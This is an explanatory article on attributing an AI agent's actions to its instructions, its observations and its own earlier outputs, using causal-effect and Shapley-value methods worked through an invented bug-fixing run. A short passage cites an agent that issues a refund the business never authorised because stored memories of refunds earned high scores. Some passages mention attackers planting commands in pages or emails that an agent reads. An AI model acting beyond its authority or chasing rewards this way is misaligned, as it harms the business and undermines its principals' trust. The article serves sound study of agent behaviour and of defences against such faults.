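# How much an AI agent's actions are driven by its own earlier outputs rather than its instructions

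## What does an agent see when it chooses its next action?

An AI agent is a language model connected by software to tools that let it take actions, such as running commands, searching the web or editing files. It works in steps until it has finished a task, and before each step it reads a record of the run so far. That record contains instructions from the developer or the user, observations (text returned by the tools), and the model's own earlier writing, which includes its reasoning, claims, plans, tool calls and summaries. As the run goes on, the model reads more of its own writing. It is still unclear how much that writing, rather than the instructions, determines what the agent does next.

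A language model on its own takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process until the response is complete. The text the model reads at each step is its context. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model) and reports that the field is converging on this definition.

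When a model chooses an agent's next action, it can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context. OpenAI describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". An agent at step 40 can seem to remember what it did at step 3 because the software sent the text of step 3 again. OpenAI's servers can store a conversation so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier tokens are still processed as input and billed.

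### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from the instructions and the user's request and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final reply or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the request and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final reply. Everything from the user's message to that reply counts as one turn, which could contain hundreds of tool calls.

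Each new prompt begins with the whole of the old one, unchanged. This keeps costs down, because the server can reuse its earlier computation only if the beginning of the prompt matches exactly. If the user changes a setting in the middle of a run, Codex usually preserves the match by adding a message about the change instead of editing the old message. As a result, a sentence the agent wrote at step 2 is still in the prompt, word for word, at step 200, unless something removes it.

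Researchers write this down compactly. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a defence against hostile text in tool results, define the history at a given step as the user's task together with all past actions and observations. With $x$ for the instruction, $a$ for the agent's own outputs and $o$ for the observations, the choice of the next action is

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

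Here $\pi$, the policy, is the model. The bar means "given", and the tilde means that the software draws the action at random from the model's probabilities, so two runs with identical histories can take different next actions. Each $a$ covers everything the model writes at that step, including its reasoning, remarks and tool call. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the same record into smaller pieces and label each one as user, thought, tool, observation or memory.

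Each message the model receives carries a role, and Bolin lists four in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. The assistant role marks the model's own messages, so by design the model's earlier words rank below instructions from the other three. The ranking is part of what OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Chain of Command, a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. The framework describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and experiments are needed to show whether they do.

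A message's role also doesn't reliably show who wrote it. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation on model reasoning, tool results appear as user messages in the company's programming interface. Codex inserts a message in the user role that no user typed, giving the working folder and the type of command line. Separating the three sources therefore requires tracing where the text came from and ignoring its role.

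### A wrong total in a report

The following run is invented, and short enough to keep in mind.

| Symbol | Source | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x$ | Instruction | The user asks the agent to fix a wrong total in the March sales report. |
| $a_1$ | Own output | The agent lists the project's files. |
| $o_1$ | Observation | The list includes rates.py, which holds exchange rates, and convert.py, which applies them to each order. |
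| $a_2$ | Own output | The agent writes that rates.py is the cause, and runs the report with logging on. |
| $o_2$ | Observation | A log line gives one converted amount that is too high. A wrong rate in rates.py would produce it, and so would a mistake in convert.py. |
| $a_3$ | Own output | The agent edits rates.py. |

Which source drove the edit? The instruction accounts for there being an edit at all, but it names no file. The log line fits both files equally well. That leaves the sentence in $a_2$, where the agent named rates.py before it had any evidence. (The ranking of roles is no help, because nothing in the instruction conflicts with that sentence.)

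The sentence may have caused the model to edit rates.py. But whatever led the model to write the sentence, perhaps the file's name or many similar bugs in training, could also have led it to make the edit without the sentence in its context. In that case, the claim was an early sign of the edit rather than a cause. We can't tell which explanation is right just by reading the trajectory, which is the ordered record of the run. We need a definition of influence and usually an experiment.

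How an engineer should fix the agent depends on whether the sentence drove the edit. If it did, the remedy is to stop the agent from naming a culprit before it has run anything. If the model would have edited rates.py anyway, deleting the sentence won't help, but a more informative log line probably would.

The answer also affects who is responsible for a bad edit. If the user had written "it's probably the rates", the user would share the blame. If the log had clearly pointed to the wrong file, the people who maintain it would be partly responsible. But if the agent's own unsupported claim led to the edit, neither the user nor the log's maintainers did anything wrong, and the question is whether whoever built or deployed the agent is responsible. Qian and colleagues describe a case in which a customer asks about a late delivery and the agent issues a refund that the business never authorised.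 Nobody would notice the fault, because nothing has crashed and the customer may well be pleased. In their example, the agent issues the refund because of a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high scores.

The same question already matters in security, because an attacker can plant a command in a web page or an email that the agent will read. He and colleagues therefore ask whether the user's intent supports each tool call or an observation induced it. The rates.py case needs a third category, because the most likely cause is the agent's own earlier output.

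The influence of earlier outputs also matters when deciding how far to trust a long run. Someone who gives an agent a day's work may check the instruction carefully and look at little else until evening. That is sensible if the instruction continues to guide the agent throughout, but much less so if a wrong sentence the agent writes in the first ten minutes can affect the remaining hours. Still, influence from earlier outputs is not in itself a defect, because an agent needs to follow its plans and would have to start from scratch at every step if its notes had no effect.

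### What stays in the context

The formula conditions the next action on the entire history. Real agents often see only part of that history, or something different, and the cuts affect some of the three sources more than others.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Whether that reasoning stays in the context for later turns depends on the model. By default, Claude Opus models from 4.5 on, Claude Sonnet models from 4.6 on, and newer families up to Claude Fable 5.2 keep the reasoning from all earlier turns. Older Claude models keep only the reasoning from the turn in progress. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* gives the default as "all turns" for the GPT-5.6 models and "current turn" for earlier ones. Conversations with older models therefore had less of the model's own writing in the context than the same conversations would have today.

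The two rules differ only once the user sends another message. A loop of tool calls is a single turn, and within it Anthropic requires developers to send the model's reasoning back, while OpenAI's *Reasoning models* strongly recommends it. Under either rule, an agent that takes one instruction and then makes 300 tool calls should have all its reasoning in the context, provided the developer sends it back and nothing else trims the history.

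Outsiders can't read most of this text. Anthropic returns at most a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, and the full version is sent back and forth in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on its newest models, each piece of reasoning is tied to everything before it. If a developer alters an earlier message, the later reasoning fails a check, and the server either rejects the request or drops that reasoning. So a researcher using those models can't delete "rates.py is the cause" and hold the later reasoning fixed to see whether the agent still makes the edit.

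Old tool results are often removed next. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature developers can switch on for long runs. Once the prompt passes a threshold, 100,000 tokens by default, the server replaces the oldest tool results with a placeholder and keeps the three most recent. It leaves the model's own tool calls in place unless the developer chooses otherwise. Anthropic reasons that the model has already processed the old results and no longer needs them. In a longer version of the rates.py run, this would remove the log line that matched two files and leave the sentence that named one of them.

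When a history nears the limit of what the model can take in, the software can ask the model to summarise it and then continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction. In Anthropic's example of a version that runs on the developer's side, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to a single message of two or three thousand. That message has the assistant role and replaces the whole message list, including the user's request. The standard prompt asks the model to record the user's core request, the decisions so far and the reasons for them, the approaches that failed, and any promises to the user. After that, the model sees the earlier instructions and observations only in its own paraphrase, apart from any system prompt, which is sent separately. The paraphrase could turn a request to fix a wrong total into a request to fix a wrong rate, though whether such errors happen in practice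 is a separate question.

OpenAI's compaction keeps all user messages verbatim and replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with one encrypted item, according to documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on the company's developer forum. An example in OpenAI's reference pages shows the user's sentence intact, followed by the encrypted item. The instruction therefore keeps its wording, but OpenAI does not intend people to be able to interpret the encrypted item.

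An agent's own output can also come back to it as a tool result. Some agents keep notes in a file, which Anthropic recommends for long tasks, and read them later. Similarly, if an agent rewrites a code file at step 5 and reads it again at step 50, the text arrives as an observation even though the agent wrote it. Anyone dividing influence among $x$, $a$ and $o$ has to decide where such text belongs.

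### How much of the text is instruction?

Suppose the instructions take up 2,000 tokens, and every step adds 300 tokens of own output and 700 of observation. These are round numbers for the sake of arithmetic. After $n$ steps the instruction's share of the context is

$$\frac{2000}{2000 + 1000n}$$

which falls roughly as $1/n$ once the run is under way. The longest run in the table below is the longest that would fit into GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens.

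| Steps so far | Tokens in context | Instruction | Own output | Observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 12,000 | 16.7% | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| 100 | 102,000 | 2.0% | 29.4% | 68.6% |
| 100, old tool results cleared | 34,100 | 5.9% | 88.0% | 6.2% |
| 920 | 922,000 | 0.2% | 29.9% | 69.8% |

The fourth row uses Anthropic's default settings for clearing tool results, assumes one tool call per step, and ignores the few tokens the placeholders take up. Clearing raises the agent's own output from under a third of the context to almost nine tenths, even though the agent has written nothing new.

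The share of the context that a piece of text takes up doesn't measure its influence on the agent's next action. If the user had added "do not edit rates.py" to the request, those words would be perhaps six tokens, less than a hundredth of one percent of the context after 100 steps, but they would rule out $a_3$ entirely if the model obeyed. A file listing a hundred times as long might make no difference. Length does have some effect, since Anthropic reports that all models recall information from the context less accurately as the context grows, and an instruction could lose some of its force that way. But a table of percentages doesn't show how large that loss is. The agent's remark that rates.py is the cause is about as short as the imagined prohibition, and we can't judge its effect from its length either.

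## What does it mean for an earlier output to drive an action?

An earlier output drives an action to the extent that the model would have been less likely to take the action without it. To ask what drove the edit to rates.py is therefore to compare two contexts: the real one, and one that lacks the source in question or has something else in its place. If $h$ is the real history and $h'$ the altered one, the influence of the source on action $a$ is

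$$\pi(a \mid h) - \pi(a \mid h')$$

A single rerun could end differently by chance, so the formula compares probabilities. A researcher who can't read the probabilities directly from the model can estimate them by sampling the next action a few hundred times from each context. A source can also affect how likely other actions are. For example, without the sentence about rates.py, the agent might open convert.py or ask the user a question. Half the sum of the absolute changes in probability across all possible actions measures the whole shift.

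Suppose an engineer has measured how likely the agent is to make the edit with every combination of three sources in its context: the instruction (I), the observations (E, for evidence) and the agent's own outputs (S, for self). The numbers are invented.

| Sources in the context | Probability of the edit |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.05 |
| I | 0.30 |
| E | 0.10 |
| S | 0.60 |
| I and E | 0.40 |
| I and S | 0.70 |
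| E and S | 0.75 |
| I, E and S | 0.80 |

Deleting the agent's own outputs from the full context lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.40. Deleting the observations instead lowers it to 0.70, and deleting the user's instruction lowers it only to 0.75. The agent would never have opened the project without the instruction, yet this small drop makes it look as though the instruction hardly mattered.

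### Direct and total effects

The request had most of its effect before the engineer deleted it. The agent had already responded by listing the files, naming a culprit and running the report, and all of that is still in the transcript.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) defines the total effect of a cause as the change in the outcome when we change the cause and let everything downstream respond. The direct effect is the change in the outcome when we change the cause but hold the steps in between fixed. In a hiring case, the direct effect of an applicant's sex excludes any influence through the applicant's qualifications. Deleting the instruction from a finished transcript measures the instruction's direct effect, because the plan that the model wrote in response stays in the transcript.

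To measure the total effect, the engineer has to restart the run without the instruction. Assume for simplicity that the instruction always leads to the same outputs and observations, and that without it the agent writes and observes nothing. The total effect is then 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, fifteen times the effect measured by the deletion.

We can split the 0.75 into direct and indirect effects in two ways, and *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) sets out the algebra for both. If we start from the full context and remove the instruction first (0.80 to 0.75), then everything it led to (0.75 to 0.05), the direct effect is 0.05 and the indirect effect is 0.70. If we start from the empty context and add the instruction first (0.05 to 0.30), then the rest (0.30 to 0.80), the direct effect is 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.50.

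The 0.25 is what Pearl calls the natural direct effect, which is the cause's effect when the steps in between are held at the values they would have had without it. The 0.70 is his natural indirect effect. Together they come to 0.95, which is more than the total effect. Pearl shows that the two always add up to the total in linear systems, where the effect of one variable doesn't depend on the level of another. Here it does depend, because the instruction contributes less once the agent's plan is in the context.

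An instruction's effect can also depend on an earlier output. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because the patient would take no aspirin without treatment, but it would have an effect if a doctor fixed the aspirin at some positive dose. Similarly, an instruction such as "apply the fix you proposed" has no effect in an empty context but a large effect once the agent has proposed a fix.

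These quantities are hard to measure in patients, because an experimenter would have to test the same person both with and without the treatment. They are much easier to measure in a model, because an experimenter can give it the same context a thousand times, with and without the instruction, provided the developer's tools allow edits to the history.

### The words and the world

The agent's own outputs also have direct and total effects, and they influence later actions in two ways. Their text stays in the context, and any commands they contain change something outside the model, and the agent receives that change as an observation.

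The output $a_2$ acted through both, since it left the sentence naming rates.py and turned on the logging that produced the log line. The table counts that line under E, although the line wouldn't exist without the agent's command.

Deleting an earlier output may not remove its effects. Suppose the agent had decided that the rates were wrong and therefore logged only the rate lookups. The log would have contained plenty about rates.py and nothing about convert.py, and it would have looked like independent support for the agent's guess. Deleting the guess would leave the lopsided log in place. Similarly, if the agent has edited rates.py, an experimenter can delete every mention of the edit, but the file on disk will still be different.

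Two experiments can measure how an earlier output affects what the agent does. The first measures the effect of the words by changing the sentence, keeping everything else the same, and sampling the next action. The second measures the effect of everything the output led to. It goes back to the step where the agent wrote the sentence, replaces it, restores the files to their state at that moment, and lets the agent continue from there. Each such continuation is a rollout.

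*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats a tool call and its result as a single component, on the grounds that they form one interaction. That avoids having to decide whose output the log line is, but the resulting scores can't separate the influence of the call from that of its result.

### Relaying the instruction or adding to it

The agent's own outputs can have a large effect on its actions even when it is following its user's instructions. If it had written "the user wants the March total fixed" and then acted on that note, the note would only be relaying the instruction. But "Rates.py is the cause" added information that neither the user nor the files had supplied. An arithmetic error or a habit such as always editing the first plausible file would also be an addition. Only additions compete with the instruction, and the 0.40 that the engineer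 measured for S combines the effects of additions and relayed instructions.

One way to separate them is to change the instruction and see whether the output changes with it. If the user asks about April instead of March, the agent's note about the March total should become a note about the April total. If the agent blames rates.py whatever the user complains about, the claim comes from habit. If the same instruction leads it to blame rates.py in some rollouts and convert.py in others, the claim was partly due to chance.

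Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, work through a chain of the same shape. The season affects the temperature, and their model predicts bike rentals from the temperature alone. Say that each extra degree adds one rental, that the season by itself would lead us to expect a day four degrees above the yearly average, and that the day is in fact five degrees above it. There are then three ways to credit the five extra rentals:

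| Rule | Season | Temperature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct effects only | 0 | 5 |
| Indirect effect split evenly | 2 | 3 |
| Root cause takes the indirect effect | 4 | 1 |

Heskes and colleagues reject the first rule as counterintuitive and think the choice between the other two depends on context. They cite psychological research suggesting that people mostly credit the root cause when events follow one another in time.

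For an agent, the instruction corresponds to the season and the plan to the temperature. Under the root-cause rule, we credit the plan only with what it added to the instruction, because only that part could compete with the instruction. To apply the rule, we have to know what plan the instruction would normally have produced, which takes many rollouts from the instruction alone.

### Dividing the credit

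The engineer began with the simplest way to score the three sources, the leave-one-out score. A source's score is the drop in the action's probability when we remove that source from the full context. The scores are 0.05 for I, 0.10 for E and 0.40 for S. They add up to 0.55, although the three sources together raised the probability by 0.75.

The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 result in game theory about sharing out a team's winnings, accounts for the whole 0.75. Imagine adding the parts to an empty context one at a time and noting how much each raises the probability when it goes in. The Shapley value is a part's average contribution over every order in which we could add them. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, a method for tracing a model's output to passages in a long context, write it as

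$$\phi(T_i) = \sum_{R} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(R \cup \{T_i\}) - v(R)\big]$$

where $T_i$ is the part, $n$ is the number of parts, $R$ runs over every set of the other parts (including the empty one), and $v$ is the probability of the output given the parts in the brackets. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $R$ go in before $T_i$. Three parts have six orders:

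| Order of adding | I | E | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I, E, S | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| I, S, E | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| E, I, S | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| E, S, I | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| S, I, E | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| S, E, I | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.167 | 0.092 | 0.492 |

Each row adds up to 0.75, so the averages do too. Both methods put the agent's own outputs first, but leave-one-out ranks the observations above the instruction and the Shapley value ranks them below it.

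They disagree because leave-one-out measures only what a part contributes when it is added last. The instruction adds 0.25 or 0.30 when S is not in the context, but only 0.10 or 0.05 when it is, because the agent's own outputs already supply most of what the request would add. The log line, by contrast, adds 0.05 to an empty context and 0.15 to one that holds only the agent's outputs, presumably because a strange amount in a log looks more incriminating once somebody has named a suspect. Leave-one-out therefore gives an instruction a lower score when the agent has restated it, and averaging over orders restores some of the credit.

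*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lists four conditions for sharing credit, and the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies all four: the credits add up to the total; a part that never changes anything gets zero; two parts that always contribute equally get equal credit; and if we combine two measures of value, the credits combine in the same way. Frye and colleagues argue against the equal-credit condition. If one part causes another, they say, we might want the cause to get all the credit, which we can arrange by averaging only over orders in which causes precede their effects. In the rates.py run, the instruction would get 0.25 if we put it first, as this rule requires, and 0.05 if we put it last.

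Their example is a neural network that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Sex gets relatively little credit under the ordinary Shapley value. It gets the most credit of any feature when age, sex, race and native country must be added before the others, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which help to predict income. An instruction that acts mainly through the agent's plan would likewise get more credit if it had to be added before the plan.

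However, a fixed order can give one input all the credit for a result that depends on two. Heskes and colleagues consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Neither input is useful without the other, and the ordinary Shapley value credits them equally. With a fixed order, whichever input comes second gets all the credit. An agent told to "edit whichever file is named in the log" would present the same problem, since revealing the run in time order would give nearly all the credit to the log, which comes after the instruction.

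Chen and colleagues compared time-order scores, computed by revealing the run in order, with leave-one-out scores on real agent runs. A language model labelled each run with one root cause, and people checked the labels. Among actions that served the user's task, where the labelled cause is typically the user's request, 292 had at least one other component between the cause and the action. Time-order scores ranked the labelled cause first in 47% of these, compared with 12% for leave-one-out. When no component came between the cause and the action, both methods ranked the cause first every time. We'd expect this pattern if the agent's intermediate steps relay the request, though the study didn't test that explanation. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out did better, at 54% against 34%.

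### When either would do, and when both are needed

Suppose the user had also written "it's probably the rates". The context would then contain two remarks attributing the problem to rates.py, and either alone might be enough to cause the edit. If so, the agent would still make the edit after one remark was deleted, and each would get a leave-one-out score near zero. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, warn that removing parts one at a time can give almost no credit to related parts that together matter a great deal.

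Wang and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a user asks when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One passage in the context states the correct date, and another is an attacker's command to output that same date. Removing the command has little effect on the output, so an investigator who relied on leave-one-out could miss it.

The Shapley value splits the credit evenly between two such parts, which hides the redundancy. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that two models that always give identical responses each get positive Shapley credit, even though we could drop either one without losing anything. So a large Shapley value for "rates.py is the cause" doesn't guarantee that deleting that sentence would prevent the edit.

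If the action needs both parts, leave-one-out has the opposite problem. Removing either part prevents the action, so each gets full credit and the total is 200%. Epidemiologists run into this when they estimate what fraction of a disease is due to each exposure. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions can sum to more than 100%.

Removing a part tests whether it is necessary, while including it alone tests whether it is sufficient, and the results can differ widely. In the rates.py table, the agent's own outputs come close to sufficient (0.60 alone, against 0.80 for everything), but they aren't strictly necessary, since the probability is still 0.40 without them. The instruction is barely necessary, and the probability is only 0.30 with it alone. Tests of sufficiency can miss parts that work only in combination. Given "Alice is taller than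 Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", a model can conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie, but neither sentence supports the conclusion alone, as Wang and colleagues point out. Qian and colleagues rank sentences by the sum of their necessity and sufficiency scores.

### What goes in the gap?

So far "without the sentence" has meant deleting it. Deletion is easy, but it can leave a transcript that no real run would produce, such as one with a log but no command that created it, or with a later "as I said" that refers to the deleted sentence. Frye and colleagues describe the same problem in census data, where combining two records can produce a husband who has never married. If the model reacts to the oddity, the experiment measures that reaction as well as the effect of removing the content.

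Replacing the sentence with neutral filler, such as "Let me look into this", removes the claim but keeps the structure of the conversation. Replacing it with a corrected version ("the mistake could be in rates.py or convert.py") measures the effect of making a wrong claim rather than a right one. The correction could well make the edit less likely than deletion would, because it names another file that might contain the mistake. The original sentence's measured influence would then be higher, even though the sentence and the model are the same.

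Covert and colleagues prove that, for ordinary predictive models, only one method of removal respects both the laws of probability and the data. This method averages over the values the missing part was likely to have, given the parts that remain. A rough equivalent for an agent is to have the model regenerate its step many times and average over the results. The replacements then sound like the model, and the transcripts are plausible.

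But suppose the model identifies rates.py as the cause in nine of every ten attempts. Most of the replacements will then contain the same claim, so the probability of the edit will hardly change and the measured influence will be close to zero. That result is a sensible measure of whether that particular draw mattered, but it is very weak evidence about whether the agent's habit of naming a culprit led to the edit. To test that, the engineer would need to replace the claim with filler or a correction.

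### Why there is no single percentage

Covert and colleagues examined 26 methods for explaining models and found that three choices define each of them: how to remove a part, what behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the effects of many removals. All three affect the percentages. Here are five ways of dividing the credit for the same edit, all from the eight probabilities in the first table:

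| Method | I | E | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out, as a share of 0.75 | 7% | 13% | 53% |
| Shapley, probability | 22% | 12% | 66% |
| Shapley, log-odds | 27% | 14% | 59% |
| Shapley, whether the edit is more likely than not | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Time order (I, S, E), log-probability | 65% | 5% | 31% |

The log-odds of an event is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The fourth row treats the behaviour as a yes or no, counting the edit as a yes if its probability is above 0.5, and the agent's own outputs decide that in every order. The last row uses the kind of score that Qian and colleagues compute, which depends on ratios. Going from 0.05 to 0.30 multiplies the probability by six, while going from 0.30 to 0.70 only a little more than doubles it, so the instruction scores much higher than the agent's own outputs.

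Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, report that switching between probability, log-odds and a yes-or-no decision can change which feature ranks as most important, and even whether a feature counts for or against the outcome. There are also many ways to set up the Shapley value, and they give very different results. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this makes it meaningless to call the Shapley value the unique fair method, as its users often do.

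The question "What percentage of the edit came from the agent's own outputs?" therefore has no answer until someone makes these choices, which should depend on the purpose of the measurement. An engineer who wants to remove unsupported claims from the context before each step should measure how much the probability of the edit drops when only those claims are removed. Someone deciding whether the user shares the blame for a bad edit needs the total effect of the instruction, including its effect through the agent's plan.

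It also matters which runs go into the average. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) distinguishes two comparisons. The first is between a population in which everyone has an exposure and one in which nobody does. The second is between the population as it is and one in which nobody has the exposure. The second suits harmful exposures such as smoking, and people who never smoked add nothing to the difference it measures. Suppose the agent names a culprit too early in one run out of five, and that in each of those runs the claim raises the probability of a bad edit by 0.40. Removing those claims would lower the rate of bad edits across all runs by 0.08.

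## Why would a model follow its own earlier outputs?

An agent often has good reason to follow its own earlier work. Suppose a fix needs changes in two files, and two designs would work equally well. Once the agent has built half of one design, it has to carry on with that one. An agent's notes can also hold evidence that has since left the context. If the agent read rates.py and noted that the euro rate was a month out of date, and the software then cleared the file's contents from the context, the note is the only record left and the agent ought to trust it.

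It is harder to see why the sentence in $a_2$ would affect the agent, because the sentence rested on no evidence and so gave the agent no new reason to suspect rates.py. But the way language models are trained still gives us reason to expect an effect. Models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, and in that stage of training they never have to continue from their own mistakes.

### Errors as clues

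In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, mostly written by people. To predict well, it has to work out what kind of text it is reading. For example, a page with three spelling mistakes will probably contain a fourth. Models pick up such patterns from the context without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. This lets a user teach a model a new format with a few examples. An agent's transcript also serves as a set of examples, so the model may continue the patterns in its own earlier outputs, including any errors.

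Suppose, for illustration, that half the programmers in the training data are careful and put a bug in 5% of their functions, while the other half are careless and put a bug in 30%. Before reading any of a file, the best estimate of the chance that the next function has a bug is 17.5%. After one buggy function, the odds are six to one that the programmer is careless, and the estimate rises to 26.4%. After two, it is 29.3%. If the model wrote the first bug itself by chance during sampling, a pure text predictor would still raise its estimate in the same way, even though no careless programmer wrote the bug.

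This doesn't make bugs more common overall. A perfect predictor that writes whole files from scratch will reproduce the mix in its training data, so 17.5% of functions will have bugs at both the start and the end of a file. An early bug only makes it more likely that the file is one of the careless ones. If prediction is the whole explanation, errors will cluster in some runs, and a researcher who averaged the error rate over many runs could miss this clustering.

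An early case comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model. Codex wrote buggier code after a prompt with subtle bugs than after a clean one, even when the prompt told it to write correct code. The paper argues that confusion is unlikely to be a large factor, because public code is full of similar off-by-one errors. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the gap between the two kinds of prompt grew with model size, although larger models wrote more correct code overall. The prediction account explains this well, since buggy code probably comes before more buggy code in the training data and a better predictor will copy that pattern more faithfully. However, the experimenters supplied the bugs, so the result doesn't show whether a model's own bugs have the same effect.

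### The prize-or-frog problem

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, shows exactly where this kind of inference goes wrong. Its smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The prize's location, $\theta$, is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened ($a$) and what was inside ($o$, +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog), but omit $\theta$.

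The model predicts the expert very well. It can't guess which box the expert will open, so it gives each a probability of one half. Once the expert has opened box 1, Bayes' rule gives the location of the prize:

$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{P(a{=}1 \mid \theta{=}1)\,P(\theta{=}1)}{\sum_{\theta} P(a{=}1 \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)} = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

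It follows that $P(o{=}{+}1 \mid a{=}1) = 1$. This is correct, because the expert never opens the wrong box.

When the model itself plays, it picks a box at random according to its probabilities. If it picks box 1 and then applies the same formula to its own choice, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

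The cause is confounding, in which a hidden factor influences both of the things whose relationship we are studying. Here the location of the prize determined both the expert's choice and the outcome, so the expert's recorded choice carried information about the location, while the model's own choice carries none. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a farmer's sprinkler. The season affects how long the farmer runs the sprinkler and how much it rains, and both the sprinkler and the rain make the pavement slippery. If we see the sprinkler running for hours, we can infer something about the season, but if we turn it on ourselves, we learn nothing about the season, even though the pavement still gets wet.

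The do-operator is the notation for this second case. Writing $\mathrm{do}(a)$ instead of $a$ means that we set the action from outside, so we delete the link from its usual causes to it and leave everything else as it was. In the prize-or-frog problem, the link from $\theta$ to $a$ disappears, and the choice no longer changes the belief about the location:

$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a{=}1)) = P(\theta{=}1) = \tfrac12$$

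The predicted outcome changes with it:

$$P(o{=}{+}1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a{=}1)) = \sum_{\theta} P(o{=}{+}1 \mid \theta, a{=}1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

So the probability of the prize falls from 1 to 1/2, which is correct. The agent can still learn from what it finds in the box. If the agent had placed the prize there instead of looking for it, certainty would be justified, because its action would then be a cause of $\theta$. Using the do-operator correctly therefore requires knowing the direction of causation.

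In longer runs, the false evidence from an agent's own actions can outweigh the real evidence from their results. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent choosing among five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The agent had learned from an expert who plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the agent counts its own play as evidence, each play of a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best one, relative to any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss should divide those odds by three, so a losing play doubles the agent's odds that the machine is the best one.

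In one simulated run of twenty plays, the agent chose the same wrong machine nineteen times and won only five times. In another run it mostly repeated a different wrong machine, and in a third it happened to settle on the best one. When the simulation treated past plays as interventions, the agent mostly or only played the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs of each kind is a small sample, but the odds show why an agent gets stuck when its past plays aren't treated as interventions.

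The rates.py run has the same structure. Suppose programmers who write "rates.py is the cause" have usually looked at the file and are right nine times in ten. A model that starts with even odds between the two files and reads its own sentence as if such a programmer had written it will become 90% confident that rates.py is the cause. The ambiguous log line doesn't change that. If the model instead treats the sentence as its own intervention, its confidence stays at 50%, and opening convert.py looks like a sensible next step.

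According to Ortega and colleagues, no delusion arises if no hidden factor affects both the expert's actions and the outcomes, or if the model can see the factor that does, because conditioning and intervening then give the same answer. For example, a model that learns where the prize is before it chooses has no reason to treat its choice as evidence of the prize's location. The effect can also become negligible when the observations are informative enough, as they might have been if the log had named the faulty function in convert.py. An agent's unsupported claims should therefore matter most when its tools return ambiguous results and it can't easily get better ones.

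A different training method, which Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, can also remove the delusion. The model takes its own action, and an expert who knows the hidden factor then shows what they would have done at that point. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, but the run continues from the model's action. Ortega and colleagues prove that a model trained this way treats its past actions as interventions. They left open how to get the same result from recorded demonstrations alone, which make up most pretraining text.

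### Correct histories in training, its own in use

Self-delusion would affect even a perfect predictor. Real models also make mistakes, and pretraining gives them little practice at continuing from their own mistakes. A model learning to predict the fifth word of a sentence reads four words that a person wrote, but when it generates a sentence, it predicts the fifth word from four words it chose itself. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) calls this mismatch exposure bias.

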